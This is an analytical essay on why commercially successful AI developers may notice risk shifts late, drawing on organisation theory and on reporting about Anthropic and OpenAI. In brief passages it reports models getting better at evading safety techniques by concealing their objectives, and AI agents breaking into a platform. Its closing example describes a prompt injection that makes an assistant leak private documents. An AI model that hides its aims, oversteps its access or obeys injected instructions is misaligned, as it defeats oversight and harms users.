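# Why commercially successful AI developers may miss shifts in their risk environment

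## The claim, its premises and the idea of a risk environment

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and sell access to them to consumers, businesses and governments. How much harm a model can do depends partly on the model and partly on outside conditions: who wants to misuse it, which computer systems are vulnerable to attack, how much its users rely on it, who else could be harmed and what regulators can stop. These conditions make up a developer's risk environment, which can change within weeks even if the model stays the same.

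The claim is that commercial success makes a frontier AI developer slower to notice, interpret and act on outside signs that its systems have become more dangerous. The comparison is with the same developer had its commercial results been weaker, not with less successful rivals, which may have problems of their own.

A simpler version of this worry was common in 2026. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported critics who think the money behind speed will always outweigh the push for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic were then both preparing to go public and needed ever better models to justify their valuations, and Goldman Sachs expected more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years. Mills also reported that some people expect the threat of civil or criminal liability to keep companies careful. Both sides assume that executives can see the danger, and disagree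 about whether executives have enough reason to act on it. The causal claim adds that success may also affect what executives see.

### The argument in five premises

1. Hazards can change while revenue keeps rising.
2. Success reduces the search for bad news: managers who have met their targets look less hard for problems than managers who have missed them.
3. As a firm grows, products and rivals take up more of its executives' attention, and outside signs of danger get less.
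4. The people who pay for growth reward release more than they reward caution.
5. After a run of releases without a visible disaster, people in the firm take the run as proof that their safeguards work.

Therefore commercially successful developers tend to respond late when their risk environment shifts.

The premises support the conclusion but do not deductively prove it, and some matter more than others. Premise 1, which concerns the world outside the firm, is essential to the argument. If danger always showed up in the sales figures, a firm that watched its sales would have advance warning. Premises 2 to 5 describe things that happen inside the firm or between the firm and its backers. Any one of them could cause some delay on its own, so evidence against premise 3, for example, would weaken the conclusion without refuting it.

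The premises also don't establish the net effect of success. Success gives a developer slack, meaning money, staff and time beyond what current operations need, and a rich developer can hire more people to look for risks than a struggling one can. The conclusion holds only if the disadvantages described in premises 2 to 5 outweigh that advantage.

Anthropic disputes premise 4. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wants AI companies to compete on safety. If customers did choose the safer model, their spending would fund caution as well as growth. The same article offers some support for premise 3. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 staff. Five people's impressions are weak evidence, and they concern headcount at least as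 much as revenue.

Anthropic's corporate governance also poses a problem for premise 4. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the prospectus for its share sale, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people affected by the company's conduct. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore cannot force faster releases by voting. Any power they have over the company comes from resource dependence, the influence that investors, customers and suppliers have over a firm that needs them.

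### Warning signs, responsiveness and success

A warning sign is information, available before a serious harm, that should raise a careful observer's estimate of how likely that harm is. The timing matters because almost any memo can look like a warning after a disaster. A sign is external if it comes from outside the firm, like a bank's report of a new kind of fraud. It does not have to prove that the harm will happen. Suppose a developer's staff put the chance of some serious misuse in the coming year at 5%, and then receive a report that is four times as likely to appear if the misuse is coming as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%, so the report is a warning sign even though the misuse will probably not happen.

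Responsiveness is how fast and how far a firm goes through three steps: noticing a sign, interpreting it as a danger, and acting on it. *Toward a Model of Organizations as Interpretation Systems* (Daft and Weick, 1984) uses a similar sequence: scanning for data, giving the data meaning, and then learning through action. Each step can fail separately. A complaint may sit unread in a support queue, an analyst may read it and blame it on one careless customer, or a safety team may take it seriously and then wait three months for an engineer. Premises 2 and 3 mostly concern noticing, premise 5 interpreting, and premise 4 acting. The match is loose, because an executive who expects investors to punish a delay also has a motive to see less danger in the evidence.

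Commercial success means revenue, growth or valuation that meets or exceeds what the firm's leaders aimed for. It does not require profit, since a developer can beat every sales target and still lose billions. Judging success by the level of revenue, by its growth or by the result against target led to different conclusions in late 2026.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, offering 980 million at $83 each in the largest flotation on record. The first day's closing price of $97.17 valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Its revenue for July to September was $16.95 billion, up 1,127% on a year earlier (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). But quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed from 144% to 47%, and costly short-term computing helped turn an operating profit of $974 million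 into an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). The first version of the prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes that loss to the rising value of the company's own stock, which required it to revalue its notes; cash flow in the first half of the year was positive. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). (Annualised revenue projects a short period's revenue over a full year, and OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates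 the figure.) OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026).

OpenAI's revenue was very large, but it had stopped growing and was below the company's own target. If complacency depends on the level of revenue, OpenAI's managers should have been complacent in December 2026. If it depends on results against target, they should by then have been looking for what had gone wrong, although a firm that is short of revenue will probably look first for ways to raise it. Targets in this industry are also very high. Mowshowitz estimated Anthropic's growth over the three months of the third quarter at 45% and called it "not good growth".

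### A rich market and a hostile risk environment

Premise 1 needs a notion of environment that keeps the market apart from the danger. Organisation theory supplies about half of one.

Early researchers mostly treated organisations as closed systems, explaining each part by the other parts, but they kept finding outside causes. *Managing Organizational Environments*, a textbook chapter by Tolbert and Hall, gives the example of Peter Blau, who set out to study how a new record-keeping system changed behaviour in a state employment office. He found that a weak labour market after the Second World War had been a major reason for the new system. In the late 1950s, Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker studied Scottish electronics firms and developed a theory of which organisational designs suit which conditions. A mechanistic firm, with fixed jobs and a clear chain of command, suits stable conditions, while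 an organic firm, with loose job descriptions and frequent communication across ranks, suits changing ones, partly because it makes more use of outside knowledge.

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch tested this idea of fit in 1967 on ten firms. Six made plastics, where products had short lives and managers often could not tell whether research would produce what a customer wanted. Two made standard containers, in effect beer bottles, and one manager in that business saw no innovation at all. The other two made packaged foods and faced a moderate rate of change. According to Tolbert and Hall's summary, the most effective plastics firms let their departments differ widely in goals, formality and time horizon, then created special posts and offices to coordinate them. Departments in successful container firms were much more alike.

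Lawrence and Lorsch studied only ten firms, but the more important limit for premise 1 is that they counted a firm as effective if it did well financially. "Fit" in this tradition means fit to customers and technology. An AI developer could have the ideal structure for a fast-moving product market and still have nobody whose job is to tell the people who decide on releases when other staff hear of a new fraud.

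In 1984 Gregory Dess and Donald Beard reduced a longer list of environmental dimensions to three. Munificence is the supply of the resources a firm needs, above all growing demand. Dynamism is change that is hard to predict. Complexity is the number and variety of outside things with which the firm has to deal. Researchers in this line commonly work out the first two from a straight line through an industry's yearly sales:

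sales in year t = a + b·t + error

munificence = b ÷ mean sales

dynamism = standard error of b ÷ mean sales

An industry with sales of 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180 over five years has a slope b of 20 and a mean of 140, so its munificence is about 0.14. Its dynamism is zero because the points lie exactly on the line. If thieves learned in the fifth year to use the industry's product to rob people who never bought it, and sales stayed the same, neither measure would change.

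Researchers have also criticized Dess and Beard's measure on other grounds. Sharfman and Dean (1991), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring the Organizational Environment*, objected that researchers had not agreed on a single set of constructs or measures, and proposed a revision of Dess and Beard's. Harris (2004), in *Organizational Task Environments*, found that measures of the same dimension agree with one another, but that the data do not clearly separate the three dimensions. That is a reason to distrust fine comparisons between industries, but it does not weaken premise 1, which requires only that no part of the measure captures harm.

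A standard definition of an organisation's environment covers everything outside the organisation that influences it or might do so. A risk environment also includes people whom the firm's systems can hurt, many of whom have no influence on the firm until they sue it or persuade a regulator to step in. One can still ask Dess and Beard's three questions about both the risk environment and the market, and the answers can differ considerably.

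| Dimension | In the market | In the risk environment |
|---|---|---|
| Munificence | Demand and capital are plentiful | Serious harm is hard to cause and easy to contain; the opposite is hostility |
| Dynamism | Products, prices and rivals change unpredictably | Misusers' methods and exposed systems change unpredictably |
| Complexity | There are many kinds of customer and supplier | There are many kinds of misuser, victim and regulator |

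There is some reason to expect the AI market to grow richer and the risk environment more hostile at the same time. An improvement that helps a programmer find flaws in software can also help an attacker find them. And each new customer adds a person or a company's computer system that an error can affect.

Events in 2026 fit this pattern. In the year that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold, the company told investors that bad actors had already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks. It also said that its own models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how far the models share its aims might decline as a result. Nolan (2026) quotes these passages from the prospectus in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. OpenAI's revenue grew by about half between the second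 and third quarters, around the time its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Companies list risks generously in a prospectus because shareholders may sue over one they left out, so the passages about what might happen are weaker evidence than the cyberattacks, which had already happened. Premise 1 is only that hazards *can* change while revenue rises, so one solid case is enough, and the premise seems safe to grant.

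The same document is evidence against a crude version of the conclusion, that success simply blinds developers, because Anthropic had noticed these dangers and described them as dangers during its most successful year. Whether it described them fully is disputed. Nolan thought the risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to sell shares, while Mowshowitz thought the same filing played the danger down quite a lot.

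### How firms choose what they see

The organisation theorist Karl Weick thought that firms partly create their own environments. In *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, Weick (1988) argued that when people act, they bring into existence events and constraints that were not there before. He called the process enactment and its product an enacted environment. An AI developer enacts its risk environment whenever it releases a model, since the release changes what misusers can do. It also partly chooses what it sees of that environment by deciding which tests to run, which logs to read and whose complaints to answer.

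Daft and Weick classified organisations by whether managers believe the environment can be analysed and whether the organisation probes it or waits for news. Managers who probe and trust analysis are "discovering", through surveys and measurement, for example. Those who probe without that trust are "enacting", and learn by trying things. Organisations that wait rely either on routine reports ("conditioned viewing") or on rumour and chance ("undirected viewing"). A firm need not use the same mode for every subject. A developer may well track its sales by the hour but depend on chance contacts for news of harm.

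Even a firm that tests its models thoroughly can miss a change in risk if its tests stop detecting gains in ability. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low" in high-stakes settings, according to an article on the site of the brokerage Webull. Anthropic also reported that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, so that they no longer registered further gains in ability, and it lowered its confidence accordingly. Anthropic recognized the problem, but staff who did not would have found the flat scores reassuring.

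This argument needs only Weick's version of enactment, in which the hazards are real and a firm's own choices determine how many of them its executives hear about. Linda Smircich and Charles Stubbart took enactment much further in 1985. According to Managing Research Library's summary, their theory replaces the concrete, material environment with a largely symbolic world that people create together. Taken literally, this would mean there was nothing external for a developer to miss. But a pensioner who has lost her savings to an AI-assisted fraud is poorer whether or not any manager has made sense of her loss.

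### Missed, unforeseeable and accepted

A developer that fails to prevent a harm has often not missed the danger, though outsiders tend to say it has. A developer might, for example, sell a model that can imitate voices.

In one version of the story, four banks write to the developer's support desk over two months about thieves who phone elderly customers and imitate their grandchildren's voices. The desk closes each letter as a separate complaint, and the developer learns of the pattern from a newspaper. This is a missed shift because the developer had the information, but nobody in charge changed their mind in response to it.

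In another version of the example, no bank has written to the developer. A telephone company changes its system for confirming callers' identities overnight, without telling anyone, and by morning thieves have found that they can now get into bank accounts by imitating a voice. The developer had no warning sign to notice, so the shift was unforeseeable and the developer's responsiveness is not in question.

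In the last version of the example, the banks send letters, the desk counts them, and the chief executive reads an estimate that the frauds will double by spring. She keeps the product on sale because a rival is about to launch a similar one, and gives her deputy this reason in an email. She has knowingly accepted the risk rather than overlooked it, though one may think her decision disgraceful.

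Under premise 4, missing a risk can be hard to distinguish from accepting it. Pressure from investors might lead an executive to weigh a harm and go ahead anyway, or to put off the meeting where she would have had to weigh it. A workable rule is to call a risk accepted only if somebody with the authority to stop the product considered the harm and chose to continue. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as an executive who lets it be known that she would rather not see an estimate of the harm.

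A developer that carelessly overlooks a hazard and one that knowingly accepts it look the same from outside, because both keep selling the product. Distinguishing them requires dated records of who knew what, which companies rarely publish. Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026, is a partial exception. If the company is slow after that date to deal with a hazard the prospectus describes, the reason cannot be that nobody had noticed it.

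## Does past success reduce the search for bad news?

Premise 2, that managers who have met their targets look less hard for problems, comes from a theory of ordinary business decisions that Richard Cyert and James March set out in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They assumed that managers lack the time to look for improvements everywhere and so need a signal for when to start. In their theory, the signal is the aspiration level, the result that managers treat as the line between success and failure. Managers mostly carry on as before until results fall below it, then consider alternatives one at a time and stop at the first that looks good enough.

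### How targets follow results

Managers move the line as results come in. Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, compare several rules that researchers use to describe this. In a simple one, the new aspiration level is a weighted average of the old level and the latest result:

A(t) = a·A(t−1) + (1 − a)·P(t−1)

Here A(t) is the aspiration for year t, P(t−1) is the firm's performance in the previous year, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The closer a is to 1, the more weight managers give the old target.

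Suppose that a, the weight on the previous aspiration, is 0.5, that a developer's leaders first aim for revenue growth of 100% a year, and that revenue then grows by 300% in each of three years. Their aspiration rises to 200% (half of 100 plus half of 300), then to 250% and then to 275%. If revenue grows by 150% in the fourth year, they count the year as a failure, although that growth would have exceeded their original target. Aspirations rise more slowly when a is larger. With a at 0.9, the aspiration after three years is about 154%, so growth of 150% just misses it. With a at 0.95, growth of 150% still counts as a success. *Sticky Aspirations* (Greve, 2002) links the speed of adjustment to what managers attend to, with those who focus on current performance updating faster than those who focus on past performance.

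Under this rule, a new target always lies between the old target and the latest result. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026. Its growth targets are not public, but if its leaders had hoped for more than 47%, they would have been disappointed whatever the value of a. Premise 2 therefore applies best while growth is steady or speeding up.

Cyert and March's original rule also had a term for rivals:

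A(t) = a₁·A(t−1) + a₂·P(t−1) + a₃·C(t−1)

C is the performance of comparable firms, and the three weights add up to one. Researchers disagree about the size of the weights. Sinha and colleagues mention one estimate that gives the industry's results a weight of 0.8, while *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, which uses planning data from a bank's branches, found that the previous aspiration mattered most. Sinha and colleagues also tested the rules on teams of MBA students running a simulated battery company. The version that fit best had separate effects for the firm's own record and its rivals' results, and the strength of these effects differed above and below the target.

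Rivals may matter a good deal in AI. Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, point out that people often start searching because others are doing better, even when their own results have not dropped. If three developers each aim to be first, at least two are always falling short. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, argued that when firms compare themselves with the best performers, most fail by their own standard and take more risks. That would leave few satisfied managers in the industry, which would weaken premise 2, but the added risk-taking would still be a concern.

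A bigger difficulty for the premise is that all this searching is for revenue. Managers search in the area of the failure. Executives who miss a sales target look for new customers, cheaper computing or a better product, and the missed target gives them no reason to ask who is using the product for fraud. Strictly, then, Cyert and March's theory does not imply that success on revenue reduces the search for hazards, since failure on revenue would not have started one. For hazards to set off a search in the same way, the firm would need an aspiration level for harm, such as fewer than 50 confirmed frauds a month, and leaders who treated a miss as seriously as a bad quarter. (Some firms do pursue safety and profit goals together.)

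Premise 2 can still be true if the two kinds of search are connected. The connection might be accidental. Staff who investigate why customers are leaving may discover that some left after a fraud, and a firm that isn't losing customers misses that chance to find it. The connection might also be psychological, if managers who are pleased with their results become less willing to hear from anyone who doubts them. Researchers have some evidence on the psychological connection.

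### Airlines and trucking firms after deregulation

*The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) examines whether success makes firms slow to respond when the world changes abruptly. It studies airlines and trucking, two industries very different from AI. The US government controlled entry and prices in both until it deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980. Before deregulation, airlines competed mainly by adding flights and improving service. Afterwards they could route passengers through hubs or sell cheap tickets with few extras.

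Audia and colleagues followed 25 airlines and 125 trucking firms for about five years before deregulation and five years after it. They measured past success by return on sales (profit as a share of revenue), compared with the industry median and averaged over the years before deregulation. To measure persistence, they chose seven ratios for each industry, such as an airline's marketing expenses per mile or a trucking firm's average length of haul, and counted low variation in each ratio over the five years after deregulation as high persistence. They also controlled for the firm's size, the variety of its markets and any change of chief executive.

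| Link | 25 airlines | 125 trucking firms |
|---|---|---|
| Past success and later persistence | .83 | .24 |
| Persistence and change in performance | −.82 | −.13 (borderline) |

The figures are standardised regression coefficients. The .83 means that an airline one standard deviation more profitable than another before deregulation was .83 of a standard deviation more persistent after it, other things equal.

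Audia and colleagues cite earlier studies that also link success to persistence. These covered furniture and software firms, 450 Californian hospitals and 67 semiconductor makers, and all found that good results made a change of strategy less likely. But Audia and colleagues' own measure of persistence is a little odd. It would class an airline that reorganised in the first weeks of deregulation and then held steady as persistent, and one that kept changing strategy from crisis to crisis as adaptable. Nobody observed what the managers read or whom they consulted, so the archive contains no direct evidence about search.

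The link from persistence to decline has a more serious problem, regression to the mean. Five very profitable years usually owe something to luck, and luck tends not to repeat, so the most profitable firms will on average slip back whatever they do. Audia and colleagues calculated the change in performance by subtracting the earlier figure from the later one, so a lucky early period lowers the result. Since the profitable firms were also the persistent ones, the decline attributed to persistence may reflect the end of a lucky streak. Audia and colleagues could have separated the two by including past performance in the equation for decline, but they left it out.

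The correlations they published allow a rough correction. Write s for past success, p for persistence and d for the change in performance. If s and p go into the same equation, without the other controls, the coefficient on persistence is

b = (r(p,d) − r(s,d)·r(s,p)) ÷ (1 − r(s,p)²)

where r(p,d) is the correlation between p and d, and so on. For the airlines the three correlations are −.39, −.36 and .68, which gives a b of about −.27. For the trucking firms they are −.12, −.44 and .25, and b is about −.01. So the effect disappears in trucking, and 25 airlines are too few to distinguish −.27 from zero.

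The choice of firms could also bias the results. The airlines all held certificates for all ten years, and each trucking firm had data for at least nine of its ten. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, an analysis of what people infer from watching existing companies, shows that risky practices can look profitable among survivors even when they don't raise profits in the full population. A drastic change of strategy may have been such a practice. If it ruined some carriers, leaving them out makes change look better, compared with persistence, than it was.

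The archive study therefore gives fair evidence that successful firms in these industries changed less, and weak evidence that they suffered for it.

### What successful students paid to hear

The laboratory study avoids several of these problems because Audia and colleagues assigned success at random. They had 168 graduating students each run a simulated mobile phone company as its founder, starting with 7% of the regional market and aiming for 25%. The game lasted 13 periods, each representing a year. Some players received detailed, useful advice at the start and others received little, which produced groups with high, moderate and low success.

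For the first eight periods of the game, the market grew by 20% to 30% a year. A company could gain share by entering new regions, buying radio capacity and spending heavily on sales staff and advertising. Then the game's government let companies compete across regions, and growth slowed. Extra sales staff and advertising now mostly reduced profits, while price cuts and alliances worked best. Players had received several warnings of the rule change and official notice one period ahead.

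Players could also buy information, at $25,000 of the company's money per request. They could ask about the industry, its customers, or the confidential opinions of other executives. Some of these executives had supported the founder's ideas in the past, and others had questioned his judgement. Audia and colleagues could therefore count how often successful players paid to hear from their critics, which is about as close as anyone has come to testing premise 2 directly.

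Success again predicted persistence (coefficient .40), which here meant continuing to raise spending on advertising and sales staff. Persistence in turn predicted a fall in operating profit (−.74). Correcting for past success, which eliminated the trucking result, barely changes this one. But the game's designers made the old strategy stop working after the eighth period, so the −.74 confirms that the game worked as they intended and doesn't measure how often old strategies fail in real markets.

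The more interesting results are about what players thought and bought. An asterisk marks a correlation significant at the 5% level.

| Measure after the change began | Correlation with success | Correlation with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| All information bought | .04 | .01 |
| Information from supporters | −.09 | .05 |
| Information from critics | −.18* | −.11 |
| Goal for market share | .71* | .50* |
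| Confidence in reaching a given share | .64* | .40* |
| Satisfaction with results | .56* | .24* |
| Belief in the current strategy | .31* | .29* |

The total amount of information players bought was unrelated to their success, so premise 2 in its plain form fails this test. But successful players did buy fewer reports from critics. If the three groups were about equal in size, a correlation of −.18 means that the high-success group bought roughly three-quarters of a report fewer from critics than the low-success group, over a period in which the average player bought 1.26. This modest but real effect supports the narrower premise that success makes people less inclined to consult those who disagree with them.

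It is doubtful that neglecting the critics also made players persist. Audia and colleagues concluded that it did, along with satisfaction, confidence, belief in the strategy and higher goals. When they put all these measures into one equation, the direct effect of success on persistence fell from .40 to .12, and information from critics had a coefficient of −.40. But the equation also included total information and information from supporters, which correlate with information from critics at .75 and .79. When measures overlap this much, their effects are hard to separate, and their coefficients can be large and opposite in sign even when their real effects are small. By itself, information from critics had a weak, non-significant correlation with persistence. With success as the only other predictor, the published correlations give it a coefficient of about −.05. Audia and colleagues mention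 unpublished analyses that confirmed the role of critics, but that result is hard to reconcile with the correlations they published.

Higher goals are a much more plausible explanation for staying with the old strategy. Successful players aimed for a larger share of the market, and players who aimed higher spent more on the old strategy. In Cyert and March's theory, a raised target should eventually cause a search, because results fall short of it. Players stated their goals in the ninth period, perhaps before they had missed them, which could explain why higher goals went with more spending on the old strategy instead. The successful players were working hard at a method that had stopped working, and that seems a likelier failing in an AI developer than laziness.

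Audia and colleagues asked players whether the regulator had recently made decisions that affected the whole industry. Answers averaged 5.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) and did not correlate with persistence. So most players seem to have noticed the change, and those who kept the old strategy mainly failed to interpret it or act on it. Premise 2, however, is mostly about noticing. The evidence is imperfect because players answered after seeing their final results, and the question may have reminded them of the change.

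The experiment may not generalise to AI developers, because the players were students working alone at a screen, with no board, no safety team and no real money at stake. Audia and colleagues warned against generalising to executives, and thought it unclear whether their archive results apply to high-technology industries where change is continuous and unanticipated. AI is such an industry. In both studies, the bad news was that a strategy no longer made money, and none of the firms or students had to find out whether a product was hurting people.

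### What a long run of success may do

A game that students finish in one session may be too short to show what success does to an organisation over years. Miller (1994), in *What Happens After Success*, compared companies after a long period of success with other periods in their history. He argued that after long success they become inert in structure and strategy, push a favoured way of working to extremes, gather and process less information, and fail to adapt to outside changes. The reduced gathering of information is nearly the same as premise 2, and it conflicts with the laboratory finding that successful players bought as much information as anyone.

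Histories of this kind, unlike experiments, can be distorted by hindsight. Observers who know that a firm has stumbled can easily describe its earlier confidence as a vice. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, gives the case of Dell, the computer maker. In February 2005, *Fortune* ranked it first among the world's most admired companies. Two years later, with performance slumping, Michael Dell removed the chief executive, and *Business Week* concluded that the company had "succumbed to complacency". Audia and colleagues' archival study is less exposed to this distortion because its measure of persistence comes from accounts and operating figures.

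The archive study measured success by profit, whereas AI developers in 2026 had enormous revenue and, often, enormous losses. A set of lecture slides, *Success and failure in cognitive learning*, summarises a more relevant finding by Miller and Chen that firms take fewer types of competitive action after periods of high revenue. But a firm can use fewer types of competitive action, such as price cuts or advertising campaigns, and still look as hard as ever for hazards.

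Levinthal and March argued, from earlier research rather than new data, that attention can narrow without anyone becoming lazy. They distinguished exploitation, using what a firm already knows, from exploration, pursuing what it might learn. Exploitation usually brings returns sooner and more reliably. A firm that is good at something does more of it and gets better at it, and with each improvement it gives up more by spending time on anything else. They called this the success trap.

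Looking for unknown hazards is an especially unrewarding kind of exploration. Suppose a team can spend a month either improving a coding product that already sells or reading complaints for signs of a new fraud. The improvement will raise next month's sales. The reading will probably turn up nothing, and if it does reveal a fraud, much of the benefit will go to people who are not customers. The better the coding product sells, the more revenue the team gives up by spending the month on complaints. This mechanism supports premise 2 without depending on mood.

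Promotion can make the problem worse. Levinthal and March observed that organisations promote people whose decisions turned out well, and that some of those outcomes are due to luck. If 100 managers each take a gamble every year with a 10% chance of a serious loss, about 73 of them will have had no such loss after three years. If the firm fills its senior posts from those 73, its leaders will have no personal experience of one. Levinthal and March expected an underestimate of risk, in the form of a "can do" attitude, to be especially common in young, fast-growing organisations.

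One proposed way out of the success trap is for managers to raise their targets quickly, so that they become dissatisfied and look for something new. AI developers do raise their targets quickly. But in a game played by students, the players with the highest goals stuck most closely to the old strategy, and a developer that misses a higher revenue target will look for more revenue rather than for changes in risk.

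### Survivors that move too readily

Much of this literature is about firms that fail to change direction, which seems a poor description of AI developers. *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia* (Barnett and Pontikes, 2008) instead examines why successful organisations often set off in a new direction and then fail. In "Red Queen" competition, named after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in the same place, each firm adapts to rivals that are also adapting. Firms that survive this competition become well suited to their own market, which may make them worse suited to another.

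Barnett and Pontikes used the history of 2,602 companies that made general-purpose computers in the United States. They measured a firm's experience of competition in rival-years: a firm that faces 100 rivals in each of three years has 300. In simplified form, their model of the rate at which firms fail in the market for microcomputers is

r = r* × exp(aK + bT + dM)

where r* is the rate expected from other causes, K is the number of different rivals the firm has faced there, T is its rival-years there, and M is its rival-years in the older market for midrange computers. If d is positive, each additional rival-year in midrange computers multiplies the firm's risk of failing in microcomputers by a number slightly above one. Barnett and Pontikes predicted a positive d. With a similar equation for market entry, they predicted that midrange makers with more experience of competition, especially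 recent experience, would be quicker to move into microcomputers.

As predicted, survivors of hard competition were more inclined to make the move and more likely to fail after it. Barnett and Pontikes think managers conclude from past wins that their organisation is better at change than it is.

The two studies define success and change differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that success breeds persistence. Surviving competition is different from beating an aspiration level, because a firm can survive fierce competition for years without ever performing as well as its managers hoped. The airlines persisted in how they ran an existing business, while Barnett and Pontikes studied entry into a neighbouring market. A firm could do both by taking its old methods into a new business. Both teams also blame overconfidence, though Audia and colleagues measured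 confidence only in students, and Barnett and Pontikes inferred it from the rate of entry.

For AI developers, the second mistake seems more worrying. A company that has spent years dealing with chatbot misuse may assume that it can manage the misuse of a system that controls machinery or advises patients, even though much of its experience would be irrelevant to the new hazards. Premise 2 would then be right that the company is overconfident, but wrong that this overconfidence is a loss of energy for looking at new things.

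### What stays the same when products change monthly

A developer that changes its products every month would look active in a count of launches, but its underlying policies might stay the same. Levinthal and March's idea of nested learning helps explain why. An organisation learns at several levels at once, including how to carry out a policy and which policy to have. Quick adaptation at the lower level reduces the pressure to change at the higher one. They give the example of an arms manufacturer that responds to cuts in the US military budget by selling the same weapons abroad. Sales recover, so its leaders do not need to reconsider what it makes. They argue that bosses likewise feel less pressure to respond to customers' complaints when subordinates deal with each one.

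In another version of the earlier example, the developer whose voice-imitation product thieves use against elderly bank customers has an excellent support desk. It answers every complaint and closes each offending account within a day, and engineers add a new filter within a week. Executives never reconsider the decision to sell voice imitation without checking who is buying it, because no single complaint is serious enough to prompt them. If the frauds share a cause that filters can't address, the quick repairs are part of the reason executives are slow to deal with it.

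Such repairs help, and often they are all that a hazard requires. Levinthal and March call this adaptation sensible. It becomes a problem only when it replaces a decision that someone more senior needs to make. At an AI developer, the things most likely to persist are therefore those decided above the product level: the plan to train a more capable model, sell it and spend the money on the next one; the tests a model must pass before release; the route complaints take; and the rule about who can delay a launch.

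Developers with poor sales can also patch quickly, so quick patching alone doesn't show that success is to blame. Success might contribute by paying for enough engineers to keep patching, and by preventing the bad quarters that would make executives re-examine how the company works. That is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. A direct test would follow several developers over many releases and record when each changed its tests, complaint channels and launch rules. Premise 2 would gain support if, given similar warnings, developers made these changes less often after quarters above target than after quarters below it. Anthropic's case already suggests the opposite, since the company admitted in its most successful year that some of its tests had begun to saturate.

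## How a growing firm distributes attention

According to premise 3, as a firm grows, its executives attend to products and rivals at the expense of outside signs of danger. The premise does not depend on complacency, because even an executive who is as curious as ever has limited time, and each new product, customer and office adds to what she is asked to consider.

The main theory of how firms ration attention is the attention-based view. Ocasio (1997) developed it in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* from Herbert Simon's idea that people can attend to only a few things at once and that organisations influence which ones.

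### Issues, answers and channels

In Ocasio's theory, decision-makers act on what they attend to, and what they attend to depends on their situation. The firm's rules, resources and relationships determine which people come across which topics, and in which situations.

Ocasio's evidence for the influence of situations comes from field experiments on littering by Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones. They littered even less where a single piece of litter lay on the ground, and least of all after watching someone drop litter in a clean place. Imitation alone can't explain this, because watching someone litter would then have led to more littering. His explanation is that one piece of litter on clean ground reminds people of the rule against it. The experiments support the claim that small features of a setting direct attention, though behavior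 in a car park may not be a good guide to decisions in a boardroom.

According to Ocasio, people in a firm attend to two kinds of things, issues and answers. Issues are the categories of problem, opportunity and threat that the firm can use to make sense of events. Answers are the actions available to it, such as routines, projects and proposals. People bring issues and answers together in channels, by which he means meetings, reports and procedures. A channel's place, time and agenda all affect what people attend to. Executives who meet at a factory, for example, are more likely to talk about production.

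The firm's ideas about how to succeed, its influential people, its division of labour and its resources shape the channels. A chief executive, for example, can sway a board's pay committee without belonging to it. Together with the channels, these factors form the firm's attention structure, which is the set of roles, meetings, metrics and reporting lines that determine which issues reach which decision-makers.

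A narrow focus can be an advantage. Bill Gates thought Microsoft's biggest challenge was to become the first company to stay on top through successive shifts in computer technology, and he had seen IBM misjudge the personal computer. So when Netscape took an early lead in internet software, Microsoft quickly put much of its effort into the internet. An AI developer whose leaders think the same way will probably be quick to spot a rival's new model, but that way of thinking would not make them quick to spot a new kind of fraud.

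In *Attention to Attention*, Ocasio (2011) later distinguished three varieties of attention. Attentional perspective is the outlook people bring, which makes some events look important in advance. Attentional engagement is the effort of staying with a problem, which can be directed by both perspective and events. Attentional selection is the outcome, or what people end up attending to. Premise 3 is a claim about selection, and growth could produce the pattern it describes in more than one way. If executives have too little time for engagement, a deputy might help. But if years of selling products have changed their perspective so that every report looks like a product question, the deputy will probably see reports that way too.

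### One report's route to a decision

In an invented example, a security researcher who is not a customer writes to an AI developer about its office assistant, a model that reads users' email and files. She has found that a stranger can trick the assistant into sending out private documents, and she says thieves have begun doing this to small law firms.

She has to choose a category on the form, and the choices are website faults, billing and offensive output. She chooses website faults, but in Ocasio's terms, the firm has no "issue" that fits what she is reporting. Her message reaches an inbox along with several hundred others that day, including duplicates, mistaken reports and messages from people hoping for a reward.

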